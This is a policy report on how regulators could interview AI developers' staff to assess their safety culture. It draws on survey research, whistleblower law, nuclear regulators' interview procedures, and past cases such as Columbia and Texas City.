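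Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that will win approval. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in the review *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends heavily on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of the interviewer or trouble with someone else who might find out, and an engineer describing a skipped safety test has both reasons to do so.

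Promises of confidentiality slightly improve responses to sensitive questions, according to a review of experiments, *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995). In earlier experiments, Singer and other colleagues found that elaborate assurances could make people less willing to take part, presumably because a long promise of protection suggests there is something to fear. An official who explains in two sentences who will see the notes may therefore learn more than one who opens with a page of legal guarantees.

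In at least one direct comparison, people were much more candid when they were anonymous than when they were promised confidentiality. In *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) found that 74 per cent of students who had cheated admitted it when they answered anonymously, but only 25 per cent did when promised confidentiality. The figures don't transfer to engineers describing their employer, but the distinction still matters because an official who interviews someone in person can offer confidentiality but not anonymity.

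In the most relevant experiment, Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. When asked directly, 1.5 per cent reported physical harassment by a manager. For other workers, the researchers used "garbling", in which the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints. A recorded complaint therefore did not prove that the worker had made one, but the researchers could still estimate how many workers had complained because they knew how often the system added a complaint. Garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, to nearly 6 per cent of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271 per cent. It increased reports of threats, which were more common to begin with, by only 45 per cent.

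Building rapport with the workers did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did removing the names of their teams from the data, so a friendly interviewer may not be enough to get candid answers. Garbling the responses did help, because it let workers deny having complained. The method works for yes-or-no questions in a large workforce, so an agency could use it to survey a developer's whole staff, but it can't protect an engineer who explains in detail what went wrong.

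Evidence on how another person's presence affects interview answers comes mostly from families. Tourangeau and Yan found that young people admit to less when a parent is present, while a spouse's presence makes little overall difference, probably because a spouse often knows the answer already or can't do much about it. By that reasoning, a manager resembles a parent, since a manager may learn something new and can punish the employee for it. A company lawyer would probably have a similar effect. These are inferences from household studies, which can't show how large the effect would be at AI companies.

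A US aviation scheme for reporting hazards is a good example of how much the interviewer's identity matters, although it uses written reports. The Federal Aviation Administration set it up in 1975 for pilots and others, who distrusted it because the same agency could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them, and the scheme is still running. By analogy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can't fine a developer, is better placed to hear awkward facts than the FTC.

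Employees who keep quiet with their managers may still speak to outsiders. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) describes interviews with 40 employees of various companies. Of these, 85 per cent told a researcher that they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, often because they feared looking like a troublemaker. Employees might be less candid with a government official, who, unlike a researcher, may be able to fine their employer.

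### Voluntary interviews and compelled testimony

In a voluntary confidential interview, an employee can speculate, admit uncertainty and mention small things a lawyer wouldn't think to ask about, and the official can follow up freely. But the employee can also decline or leave out the worst part, and the company may discourage people from taking part. Lying is riskier than declining, because US law makes it a crime to knowingly mislead federal officials about a material fact, even in a voluntary interview.

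Compelled testimony, given under a legal duty to answer and usually on the record, lets an agency question people who would never volunteer and produces evidence it can use in court. But witnesses prepare for it, and a lawyer will normally advise them to answer only the question, not to guess, and to say "I don't recall" whenever that is true. This advice is sound for the witness, but a witness who follows it will leave out most of what an assessor of safety culture wants to hear.

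The lawyer may also work for the employer. In the United States, company lawyers who interview staff commonly warn that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company can choose to disclose what the employee says. An engineer who has heard this warning knows that the lawyer represents the organisation the questions are about.

Requiring people to testify can make them more candid. Employees who want to talk but fear looking disloyal can tell colleagues that the law left them no choice, and a private confidentiality agreement does not normally entitle them to refuse a lawful demand for testimony. Voluntary interviews probably get franker answers from people who trust the official and are unsure of their facts, but a subpoena may be easier on people who know exactly what happened and fear their employer.

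An agency might try to get both benefits by holding confidential interviews first and then compelling testimony on the serious points. This could work once, but if staff saw that a confidential interview had led to a subpoena, they would be more careful in later interviews.

European procedure shows why it is hard to punish a company while keeping its employees' statements confidential. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must let the provider respond, and the implementing regulation gives the provider access to the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, though they may not share it with the provider. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. People who volunteer documents or information for the proceedings also agree that the Commission may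 grant this access. The employer's outside lawyers could therefore read an employee's written statement.

Uuk asked for an explicit rule that treats complainants' identities as confidential. He was concerned that businesses building products on another company's model could lose access or face higher prices if they complained. The final regulation protects confidential information in general but has no specific rule for complainants' identities. Employees depend on a developer at least as much as its business customers do, so the same argument applies to them.

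### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws reduce the risk of speaking, but they are mostly meant for people who come forward to report wrongdoing. An employee answering an official's questions about an ordinary working week may have no wrongdoing to report.

SB-53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for taking concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and may not use contracts to stop them from doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns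 and send monthly updates on their response to the person who used it.

Many useful answers would fall outside that protection. A product engineer who knows that managers pressed for an early launch may not count as a covered employee, and a tester who describes low morale is not describing a catastrophe. But the law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a tester who reports that the company skipped a step promised in its framework is probably reporting a violation. Safety staff can therefore say more under the law's protection when the framework is precise, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

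Federal whistleblower protection is patchy. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws fall short because these laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned the employees were not yet regulated. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close that gap by also covering dangers to public safety.

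Securities law protects some disclosures by staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to it. Whistleblowers invoked this rule against OpenAI's staff agreements in July 2024. Staff of listed companies are also protected if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. A poorly run safety test isn't fraud, but it may become relevant if the company told investors that its testing was rigorous.

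Federal trade secrets law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. A routine interview about safety culture doesn't start from a suspected violation, so an engineer who explains a secret training method in one may not be protected. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. It's uncertain how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco, where California law would govern a dismissal.

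Legal protections may matter less to staff than what they have seen happen to others. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Among the employees named as whistleblowers, 82 per cent said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. These people were involved in major scandals and their names became public, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk of a private interview. But it helps explain why a potential interviewee might not find legal protections very reassuring.

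### The workplace inspector's right to private questioning

An AI agency would need the right to question staff privately, which safety inspectors in other industries already have. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets US federal inspectors enter workplaces and "question privately" any employer or employee, though an employer may insist that the inspector get a warrant first. Employees may decline to talk, and the law forbids employers to punish those who agree to. Company lawyers often attend interviews with managers, because a manager's words can count as the company's own, but they have no general right to sit in on an interview with an ordinary worker.

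This law already applies to AI companies, but its purpose is to protect workers from hazards on the job. An inspector could question an engineer privately about a blocked fire exit, but would have no reason to ask about a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Congress could follow this precedent and give another agency the right to question staff privately about other subjects.

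A serious weakness of the American model is that an employee who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can't sue under that Act if the department decides not to. Retaliation in an AI company may come as a poor review six months later, after the deadline has passed.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an inspector require a person to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The witness can nominate someone to be present, and anyone else needs the inspector's permission to attend. Prosecutors can't use the answers as evidence against the person who gave them. A similar law would suit AI developers well. Engineers could tell colleagues that they had to answer, and they could admit to skipping a step without their answers being used to prosecute them. The law would also need strong rules against retaliation, because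 employers could still punish staff for what they said.

### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable objections to giving officials this much access, the strongest being that interviews could expose trade secrets. An engineer explaining why a test ran late can reveal a valuable training method without noticing. If officials interviewed staff at every leading developer, their notes would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but it does not stop hackers from stealing the notes. The EU's rules for outside evaluators suggest a partial answer, since the Commission must consider an expert's information security before appointing that person. Interviewers can also leave technical detail out of their notes, because they can usually learn who decided to release a model without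 knowing how it works.

Staff time is a weaker objection. If an agency interviewed 20 people at a company for an hour each month, the interviews would take 240 hours a year, which is trivial for a company with thousands of employees. Preparation could take far longer. If each person spent five hours with lawyers before each interview, the total would rise to 1,440 hours. Much of that time would come from the few people who run safety tests, and they could miss a test as a result. The obvious remedy is to discourage rehearsal, but employers will resist that as long as the answers can hurt them.

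Companies also need a fair chance to respond. If an unnamed employee accuses an executive of hiding a test result, she can't easily defend herself without knowing which result, but naming it may identify the employee. The EU's implementing regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing. A similar rule seems right wherever an agency plans to penalise a company. If officials only want to decide what to look into next, they can investigate the accusation without telling the company who made it, and keeping the name secret harms the executive much less.

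The most serious objection for governments is that interviews could penalize developers for being open. OpenAI was already facing a consumer-protection lawsuit by eight states in October 2026, as Engadget noted. If plaintiffs could obtain an agency's interview notes, a developer that told its engineers to speak freely would give its opponents evidence, and would look worse and pay more than one that coached them to say nothing. Legislators could prevent this by barring the use of interview statements against the company in court. The public would then lose some evidence of real wrongdoing, although investigators could still seek the underlying messages and test results through ordinary legal demands.

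## How do nuclear regulators assess safety culture by interview?

Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain have written down how their inspectors should interview staff about safety culture, in enough detail for another agency to copy. The American regulator uses a large, formal assessment for plants in trouble. Britain's regulator, ONR, has a smaller method for investigating particular problems, and also asks inspectors to note what they see of a company's culture on ordinary visits.

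### Choosing whom to interview

The NRC's procedure, 95003.02, is part of the most intensive extra inspection it carries out when a plant's performance declines. A single red finding, the most serious of the four colours the agency uses to grade safety problems, is enough to trigger this inspection. The NRC added safety culture to these inspections after the damage at Davis-Besse.

The assessors first read any safety culture assessment that outside consultants have done for the company, along with complaints about the plant's safety culture that reached the NRC in the past year. They use these to pick departments that need extra attention. They also judge for themselves whether a weak safety culture contributed to each of the problems that led to the inspection.

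A senior safety culture assessor leads the team, and the assessors need a specific NRC qualification. The NRC doesn't fix the team's size, but at least two people must independently collect information from each department.

Nuclear regulators choose interviewees at random from the company's staff lists, department by department, and include contractors. They aim to interview about 20 per cent of the workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the problems and about 10 per cent in the other main departments. They also interview every head of department and every manager above them. Suppose mistakes in maintenance led to the inspection, and the plant has 100 maintenance workers and 500 workers in other main departments. The team would interview about 20 of the maintenance workers and 50 of the others, plus the managers.

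Random selection makes it hard for the company to send only its most loyal staff. The company helps choose substitutes for people who are ill or on shift, but the assessors check who attends and question any changes. If a supervisor joins a group of ordinary workers, the assessors ask the supervisor to leave and offer a separate meeting.

Many interviews take place in focus groups, which need less of the team's time than individual interviews. Each focus group lasts 90 to 120 minutes, and a different assessor leads each of two groups from the same department. The NRC tells assessors not to use focus groups when the topic is sensitive, when there is conflict within or between work groups, or when participants worry about confidentiality. Those conditions are most likely at plants with a bad safety culture, where assessment matters most, so focus groups are least suitable there.

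At the start of a session, the assessors explain how they chose the participants and promise, as far as possible, not to attribute comments to anyone. They also warn that colleagues are listening, and that a detail only one person could know may identify them in the report. If someone seems reluctant to answer, the assessor doesn't press but makes a note to follow up later. Anyone can ask for a private interview. The NRC treats reports of wrongdoing as formal allegations, so an employee can't assume that such a remark will be used only as background.

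### Turning traits into questions

The NRC gives assessors sample questions for each of its ten traits, because few people could say anything useful if an official asked them to describe their plant's "questioning attitude". Assessors choose the questions relevant to the plant's problems and reword them for the people they interview. The NRC recommends open-ended questions for asking about behaviour, and questions with fixed answers where assessors want to compare or add up responses.

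One sample question on decision making is whether the employee, while under pressure to meet a schedule, has ever found a problem that would delay the work. The follow-up questions cover what the employee did, how the supervisor and management reacted, and whether the employee would do the same next time. The last question is especially useful because someone who stopped an unsafe job and says they wouldn't do it again is describing how the organisation treated them.

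Assessors can also ask employees whether they have the authority to stop work, and whether they have used it or considered using it in the past year. Asking whether they considered it picks up the occasions when somebody wanted to stop a job and didn't.

When assessors ask where an employee would take a safety concern, they must not suggest any answers. An employee who has to be reminded that the confidential reporting office exists probably doesn't rely on it much, even if the written policy looks good.

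Nuclear plants record problems and the company's responses in an official log called the corrective action programme. Assessors ask whether staff keep any other lists, why they do so, and whether anything on them belongs in the official log. A document request would be unlikely to produce an engineer's private spreadsheet, because the people answering the request may not know it exists.

The NRC accepts that the quality of the answers depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. It has had a training guide for inspectors, *Gathering Inspection Information Through Interviews*, since 2009.

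### From answers to findings

After each interview, the assessor writes a summary of the issues the employee raised. The team then groups its results by trait and looks for consistency. The NRC gives little guidance on how to identify themes in the notes, but the team can't use one person's account unless another source supports it. For each trait, the team must use at least two methods of gathering information, and at least two people must apply them independently.

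The rule leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement because it doesn't define how closely the results must agree or how many employees must describe a problem. If four people in a group of twelve say that managers discourage bad news, the assessors must decide whether the safety culture is weak or those four employees are just unhappy.

The NRC tells assessors to ignore low morale and job dissatisfaction unless these contribute significantly to a weakness in safety culture, and to ignore staff's dislike of a particular manager's style. This restriction is sensible because people can be miserable at work and still follow every safety rule.

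Three patterns concern the NRC most:

- Senior managers' attitudes and behaviour are clearly at odds with any of the traits.
- One critical department, such as operations or engineering, is weak in several traits.
- Most departments show some weakness in several traits.

If several methods support one of these conclusions, the inspection report lists it as a contributor to the plant's poor performance. One such finding might be that weak decision making in the operations department contributed to declining reactor safety. This is more useful than a grade for the whole plant because the company can see which department and which failure the NRC means. But the assessors already know that the plant has performed badly, so they are prone to the same hindsight bias as accident investigators.

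### Checking interviews against other evidence

The NRC requires assessors to watch people at work as well as interview them. For these observations, they use checklists of no more than 15 items, such as whether a junior employee raised a concern and whether the supervisor's response was "open and non-defensive". They aim to watch at least 25 activities in a week if observation is the main method for a trait, though 15 may be enough if it only supplements other methods. The observers first watch several activities together, compare their checklists and settle any differences.

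Inspectors can use observation to check claims that interviewees make sincerely. A supervisor may believe she talks about safety constantly, when in a meeting she mentions it once and the deadline nine times. The NRC suggests counting such mentions. It also acknowledges that people may behave differently or avoid sensitive subjects when an inspector is in the room.

The most revealing documents the assessors request are likely to be those about money and careers, including performance reviews with the names removed, the basis for managers' pay, and minutes of budget meetings. If managers earn bonuses for output and their reviews barely mention safety, an interviewer should give less weight to their claim that safety comes first. The assessors also check the official log for safety problems that someone has cancelled or downgraded.

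Finally, one or two assessors can trace a single event in depth, such as a disciplinary action or a change of management, using interviews, documents and observation. The NRC calls this an event follow-up study. It can show how a decision came about, but assessors can't generalise from one event, and later events may have changed how people remember it.

The methods work best when assessors use what they learn from each to decide what to look for with the next. Suppose engineers in two focus groups say that managers bury awkward reports. An assessor then sits in on the meeting where managers rank new problems, and sees them downgrade three without anyone objecting. The team finds many similar cases in the log for the past year, picks one, and interviews everybody who handled it. They may find that the managers had good technical reasons for the downgrade but never explained them to the engineers,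 which is a different weakness from burying reports.

### ONR's smaller studies

British inspectors work with much smaller samples. ONR's *Methods for assessing culture and diagnosing organisational problems* (2024) suggests that 16 individual interviews or eight focus groups may be enough for a skilled inspector, though organisations with several sites may need more. Inspectors should continue until further interviews stop producing new findings, which researchers call saturation.

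The NRC's larger random sample gives a better idea of how widespread a problem is, while ONR looks for an explanation. With 16 well-chosen interviews, an inspector might find out why workers ignore a rule, but could not reliably estimate how many do. Judging when interviews have reached saturation depends partly on the interviewer, because one who has stopped being curious will stop hearing anything new. ONR tells inspectors not to rely only on volunteers, since people who don't come forward often have views worth hearing.

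In its sample interview, the inspector first asks the employee to describe a typical day and notices whether the employee mentions safety unprompted. Later questions cover the greatest dangers at work, a recent job that someone stopped for safety reasons, and how management responded.

ONR explains much more fully than the NRC how to turn the answers into themes. The inspector starts with a provisional list of themes and categories, which might come from ONR's model of safety culture, and then labels passages in one or two interview transcripts. Some labels won't fit the list. For example, workers may complain that the rules are ambiguous, too general or too complicated. The inspector can group these complaints into a new category, "rule quality", and then check whether the interviews and published research support the idea that bad rules make people less willing to comply. The inspector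 revises the list, applies it to all the transcripts, and looks for evidence for and against the emerging explanation.

Interviews can reveal something that no interviewee set out to say. In one of ONR's examples, workers and managers at a site kept calling each other by the colours of their safety helmets, blue for workers and white for managers. The inspectors concluded that an "us and them" attitude ran through the whole set of interviews. The company's chief executive recognised the description and promised to improve relations.

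The analysis is slow. ONR's example study lasts ten weeks, with two for preparation, one on site, and seven for transcribing, analysing and writing up. It needs three specialist inspectors, the site's own inspector and a typist.

ONR runs these studies jointly with the company, which would be a poor model for questioning AI developers' staff. In its example, a company employee is a full member of the study team. The sample information sheet tells interviewees that taking part carries no risks. It promises pseudonyms and secure storage, but also says that ONR may have to publish the report in response to a freedom of information request. Most employees with something damaging to say would see a risk in that, particularly with a colleague on the team.

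### Noting warning signs on ordinary visits

An inspector who visits to check maintenance records can also learn about safety culture. ONR's *Safety Culture Guide for Inspectors* (2019) lists questions that inspectors can ask during routine inspections and meetings. An inspector might ask a worker, "When did you last stop a job for safety reasons?" and ask a manager when he last openly praised someone for acting in the interests of safety. Inspectors ask the same questions of people at different levels of the organisation.

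ONR tells inspectors not to treat one or a few observations as typical of the company. Inspectors record anything significant and pass it to specialists, who compare it with incident reports and the results of other inspections. If a pattern appears, ONR can ask the company whether it has noticed it too, or carry out an inspection aimed at the cause. Under a newer version of the guide, inspectors record what ONR calls "warning flags" about features of the culture.

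Inspectors can learn something even while collecting a visitor's pass or having lunch in the canteen, where they may see who sits with whom. Staff are not performing for them then. Such observations are weak evidence by themselves, but they take no extra effort and can suggest questions for later interviews.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each of the country's operating nuclear plants. Because they are there every day, they can find out whether a problem mentioned in an interview was temporary or lasting. Employees can also ask to speak to them privately if they think of something after a safety culture team has left. The main danger is that residents grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so the NRC limits how long they stay at one plant.

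### What a full assessment looks like in numbers

In 2023, ONR had Clarke, Holman and Siegl of Alliance Manchester Business School assess its own culture. *An Independent Culture Assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation* used five sources of evidence.

| Source | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Individual interviews | 19 | Nine senior leaders and board members, three specialist staff and seven outsiders, including people from nuclear companies and campaign groups |
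| Focus groups | 9, with 50 staff | People of similar seniority, in sessions averaging two and a half hours |
| Anonymous survey | 312 responses, a 50 per cent response rate | All staff had the chance to answer |
| Documents | More than 60 | Strategy papers, minutes, complaints, exit interviews and other records |
| Observations | 7 | Meetings within ONR and with nuclear companies and campaign groups |

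In the focus groups, participants wrote down each answer before sharing it, which should make it harder for the loudest person to influence the others. The researchers drew their themes from the transcripts, then met for three hours at a time to compare the sources.

They concluded that concern for ONR's reputation was an underlying assumption of its culture, in Schein's sense. This concern helped ONR influence nuclear companies, but it also made staff afraid of failure and reluctant to admit mistakes. ONR's strategy papers set out the values of being supportive, fair, accountable and open-minded, but only supportiveness clearly showed in how staff treated both each other and outsiders.

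These findings were unflattering to the organisation that commissioned the study, so the method can produce criticism of a client. It is harder to know whether the criticism was right. Apart from the three specialists, staff below the top level spoke in groups, and people who are afraid of admitting mistakes may not do so in front of colleagues. Staff could also answer an anonymous survey, but half of them didn't, and those people may have been more or less worried than the rest.

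An agency that interviews AI developers' staff would also need to examine its own safety culture. Clarke and colleagues point out that investigators of the Fukushima accident blamed regulators for putting their institutions' wellbeing ahead of public safety.

### Why ONR added a questionnaire

Interviews can explain a problem at one company, but they are a poor way to compare fifteen companies or to detect a slight improvement at one of them since last year. ONR's questionnaire, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI), makes such comparisons possible. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), reissued in July, explains how companies should use it.

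The full questionnaire has 60 items and takes about 20 minutes. Shorter versions have 30 and 15 items. It covers senior leadership, line management, accountability, challenge, reporting and "immersion", meaning whether staff feel valued and engaged. The researchers who developed it tested it on 3,480 workers at 15 British nuclear organisations.

The results suggested what interviewers should focus on. On average, the organisations scored 4.00 for whether staff felt safe reporting problems, but only 3.64 for whether staff were confident that anyone would act on the reports. ONR infers that a sense of futility may be the main barrier to reporting. Line managers scored 4.42 for consistency and senior leaders 3.79, so staff apparently trusted their line managers more.

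ONR suggests investigating any score at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the organisations' scores vary) below the industry average. For confidence in reporting, that means 3.32 or lower. About 15 per cent of organisations, or roughly two of the 15 in the sample, score that low. ONR warns that a low rank doesn't necessarily mean poor performance, because the whole industry may be doing well. It also warns companies against applying these benchmarks to small teams, where one dissatisfied person can drag down the average.

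High scores also warrant some caution. "Challenge", which includes having a questioning attitude, scored highest. Nuclear workers have been told for decades to question things, so some may have been reporting what they were taught.

ONR treats the scores as a starting point for interviews. If a company scores badly for confidence in reporting, ONR recommends focus groups and interviews to find out why employees expect nothing to happen if they report a problem. The NRC's assessors examine any survey the company has used instead of running their own. This includes checking whether managers stayed in the room while staff filled it in.

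### What would carry over to an AI developer

An AI agency could adopt much of this with little change. It could choose interviewees at random from a staff list, have two people collect evidence separately, and refuse to rely on one person's account. The question about unofficial lists would work well at a software company, where staff may discuss problems in a chat channel and never enter them in the incident register. An event follow-up study could trace one model release from the first worrying test result to the launch.

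The NRC's percentages would need adjusting for AI developers, because the teams that matter most may be small. Twenty per cent of a ten-person testing team is two people, who are too few to learn from and easy to identify. The agency should interview everyone on a team that small.

A more basic difference is that nuclear plants need a licence to operate, while AI developers in the United States and Britain don't need one to train or release a model. A licensed plant has strong reasons to hand over its staff lists and pay records and to let inspectors sit in on meetings. An AI developer that agrees to interviews could still refuse to share those records or open its meetings. The agency then couldn't meet the NRC's requirement for two methods unless it counted the company's published documents as the second.

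A licence also gives regulators a way to act on what they find. ONR links each part of its questionnaire to legal duties, so willingness to report problems, for example, is tied to a licence condition on investigating incidents. An AI agency that found staff were reluctant to report problems might have no rule to enforce, although California's SB-53 would help if the developer had broken its own safety framework.

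The NRC does a full assessment after it has measured a decline in performance. There is no agreed system for grading AI developers' safety performance, so an agency would have to choose another trigger, such as a serious incident report. The monthly interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed are closer to ONR's practice of collecting small observations over time.

Interviewers at an AI company also have less to compare the staff's work with. Written procedures cover much of the work at a nuclear plant, so the NRC's observers can check whether workers followed them word for word. An AI company's test for dangerous capabilities may be a few months old, and the engineer who departs from the plan may be the only person who has noticed that it is wrong. An interviewer can still ask who agreed to the change and whether anyone wrote down the reason.

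ONR asks workers about the greatest dangers they face partly to see whether they understand the hazards. This question is less informative at an AI developer, because AI researchers disagree about which risks are serious and an engineer who gives an unexpected answer may be well informed. Interviewers would learn more by asking what the company has decided to guard against, and whether the engineer knows what to do if it happens.

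ONR normally repeats an assessment after 12 to 36 months to measure whether a culture has changed. In that time an AI developer may replace its main model several times, reorganise its safety team and hire hundreds of people, so the second assessment would partly describe a different company. Even a ten-week study could be out of date before the report is finished. An agency would do better with short, frequent rounds of interviews, though it would learn less from each one.

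Nuclear assessors also learn from long-serving staff, who in one of ONR's examples traced the mistrust between managers and workers to an accident many years earlier that management had blamed on human error. Few people at a young AI company could give an account like that, but it is worth asking how the company made its first difficult release decision, which some staff may remember.

Shift handovers happen every day at a nuclear plant, while an AI developer may release only a few major models a year, so the agency would have fewer chances to observe a release. It could also watch more frequent events, such as meetings to review test results. Much of the work leaves a written trail, so the agency could easily count how often managers mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. But reading staff messages is far more intrusive than sitting in on a meeting, and employees who knew about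 it would probably move their frank conversations elsewhere.

ONR's benchmarks would be of little use for assessing AI developers. Fifteen organisations are already a small group for comparison, and there are fewer frontier developers than that. An agency could still compare testers' answers with managers' answers in the same company, or a team's answers from one year to the next if enough of its members remain.

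Finally, an interviewer has to know enough about the work to recognise an evasive answer. ONR's example study combines specialists in organisational behaviour with an inspector who knows the site. Most people who understand how companies train frontier models work for those companies or recently did, and government salaries are unlikely to attract many of them. An agency could pair each of the few it hires with an experienced interviewer, so that the technical expert can follow the engineer's explanation while the interviewer notices which question went unanswered.

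Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, and they would be on site daily, like the NRC's resident inspectors. But resident inspectors work for the government, and the plant's operator can't remove them for asking questions it dislikes.

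## Have earlier interview-based assessments been borne out?

Few interview-based assessments of safety culture are widely known, and most of those were made after a serious failure. Assessments made before a failure are a better test of the method because they are free of hindsight.

| Case | When the assessment took place | Did the assessors interview staff about safety culture? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
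| Space Shuttle, 2000 | Three years before the loss of Columbia | Yes, about 40 people | Unfavourable |
| BP's Texas City refinery, 2005 | Two months before an explosion | Yes, more than 100 people | Very unfavourable |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, up to 2002 | While the reactor was corroding | No | Favourable |
| Mid Staffordshire hospitals, up to 2008 | While patients were receiving very poor care | No | Acceptable |
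| Davis-Besse, 2003 | After the company found the corrosion | Yes, in 88 interviews | Unfavourable |
| BP's five US refineries, 2007 | After the explosion | Yes, hundreds of people | Unfavourable at three, better at two |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018 | After a money-laundering scandal | Yes | Unfavourable |
| Boeing, 2024 | After two crashes, but mostly before a third accident | Yes, in more than 250 interviews | Unfavourable |

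### Shuttle workers before the loss of Columbia

In July 1999 the space shuttle Columbia had two faults during launch. A short circuit knocked out controllers on two engines, and a loose pin punctured an engine's cooling tubes. Backup systems took over and the crew returned safely, but NASA's head of space flight asked for a review of the whole shuttle programme. The review team was independent of the programme but not of NASA. Its chair, Henry McDonald, ran one of NASA's research centres, and its members came from NASA, industry, universities and the armed forces.

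NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) drew mostly on technical briefings by shuttle staff and contractors. To learn about working conditions, the team also held semi-structured interviews with groups and individuals. About 40 people took part, including technicians, engineers, quality inspectors and supervisors, and roughly 70 per cent were contractors. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked the groups to comment on six subjects, such as communication and the fairness of discipline, and to rate each from 1 to 5.

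NASA's official position was that neither cost nor schedule should ever compromise safety. But workers told the team that they feared retribution for speaking out, and gave examples, including an informal punishment known as "three days on the beach". The team didn't establish whether supervisors still used it, but noted that workers believed they did. Some workers worried about seeming to "cry wolf", because problems they had reported before had not led to disaster. Others had already told an official safety panel about their concerns and wondered whether talking to the team was another bureaucratic exercise.

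The workers also described "creative clears", in which someone changed the safety guidance to save time, sometimes exposing more people to a dangerous operation. An official reading the original guidance would not have known about these changes.

The team concluded that the programme had come to accept risks because earlier flights had gone well. For example, pins had come loose in engines 19 times before July 1999 without rupturing a nozzle, so people had begun to treat pinning as a standard repair. The team also found that cost-cutting was weakening safety checks, and that workers' concerns were not reaching managers reliably. Much of the evidence for these findings came from engineering records and briefings rather than interviews. The team warned that it had interviewed a small proportion of the workforce, and recommended a separate inquiry into these problems.

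Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had damaged the orbiter's heat protection after lift-off, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* says investigators conducted more than 200 formal interviews and examined over 30,000 documents. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It found that the communication problems of 1999 had persisted, and that the programme still relied on past success as a substitute for sound engineering.

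Investigators with far more time and evidence therefore agreed with McDonald's team about the organisation. But their assessment was not independent, because they had read the earlier report and quoted it. They also knew that the shuttle had been lost, which may have influenced their judgement.

The team did not foresee the physical cause. It had time to examine little besides the orbiter, and it recommended that someone else look at the external tank. It didn't predict an accident either. McDonald (2003) told the investigators in *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* that his team had deliberately given no view on the absolute risk of flying and had said only that the next flight would probably be less risky than other recent ones.

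NASA had presented this more favourably when it released the report. It announced that the report "fully endorsed" continued flights once the agency had dealt with the immediate recommendations, and emphasised the team's praise for the workforce. NASA acted on many of the findings. According to McDonald, it stopped cutting shuttle staff and quickly added 100 inspectors at its Florida launch site, but he was disappointed that it had not carried out more of his team's roughly 120 recommendations.

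The accident investigation also showed how little interviews with the wrong people can reveal. NASA first told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. In "interview after interview", the Board heard that the long history of foam strikes had raised no safety-of-flight issues. If it had stopped there, its interviews would have supported the assumption that contributed to the loss of the shuttle.

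### The warning at Texas City

In late 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to assess its safety culture. The consultants interviewed more than 100 people and collected about 1,000 questionnaires. They reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. On 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180.

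The BP refinery is the well-known case that comes closest to an interview-based warning that proved correct. Workers knew the refinery was dangerous and said so when asked. Its injury rate, which BP followed closely, made it look much safer because the rate mostly counted everyday accidents such as slips and falls.

Even so, the managers who hired the consultants already had reason to expect bad news, because three workers had died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. The consultants also had not identified which unit would explode or said when. Their findings would have justified urgent action across the refinery, but an inspector would still have had to find the faulty equipment.

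### Davis-Besse's favourable ratings

In March 2002, FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the plant's reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining that was never meant to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that a senior Nuclear Regulatory Commission official admitted the damage had taken his agency completely by surprise.

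The NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer throughout. From April 2000, when the agency introduced its colour grades, until the discovery, it gave the plant only green, the best grade. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an inquiry by Congress's audit agency, found that the ratings combined inspection results with performance figures reported by the company, neither of which directly assessed safety culture.

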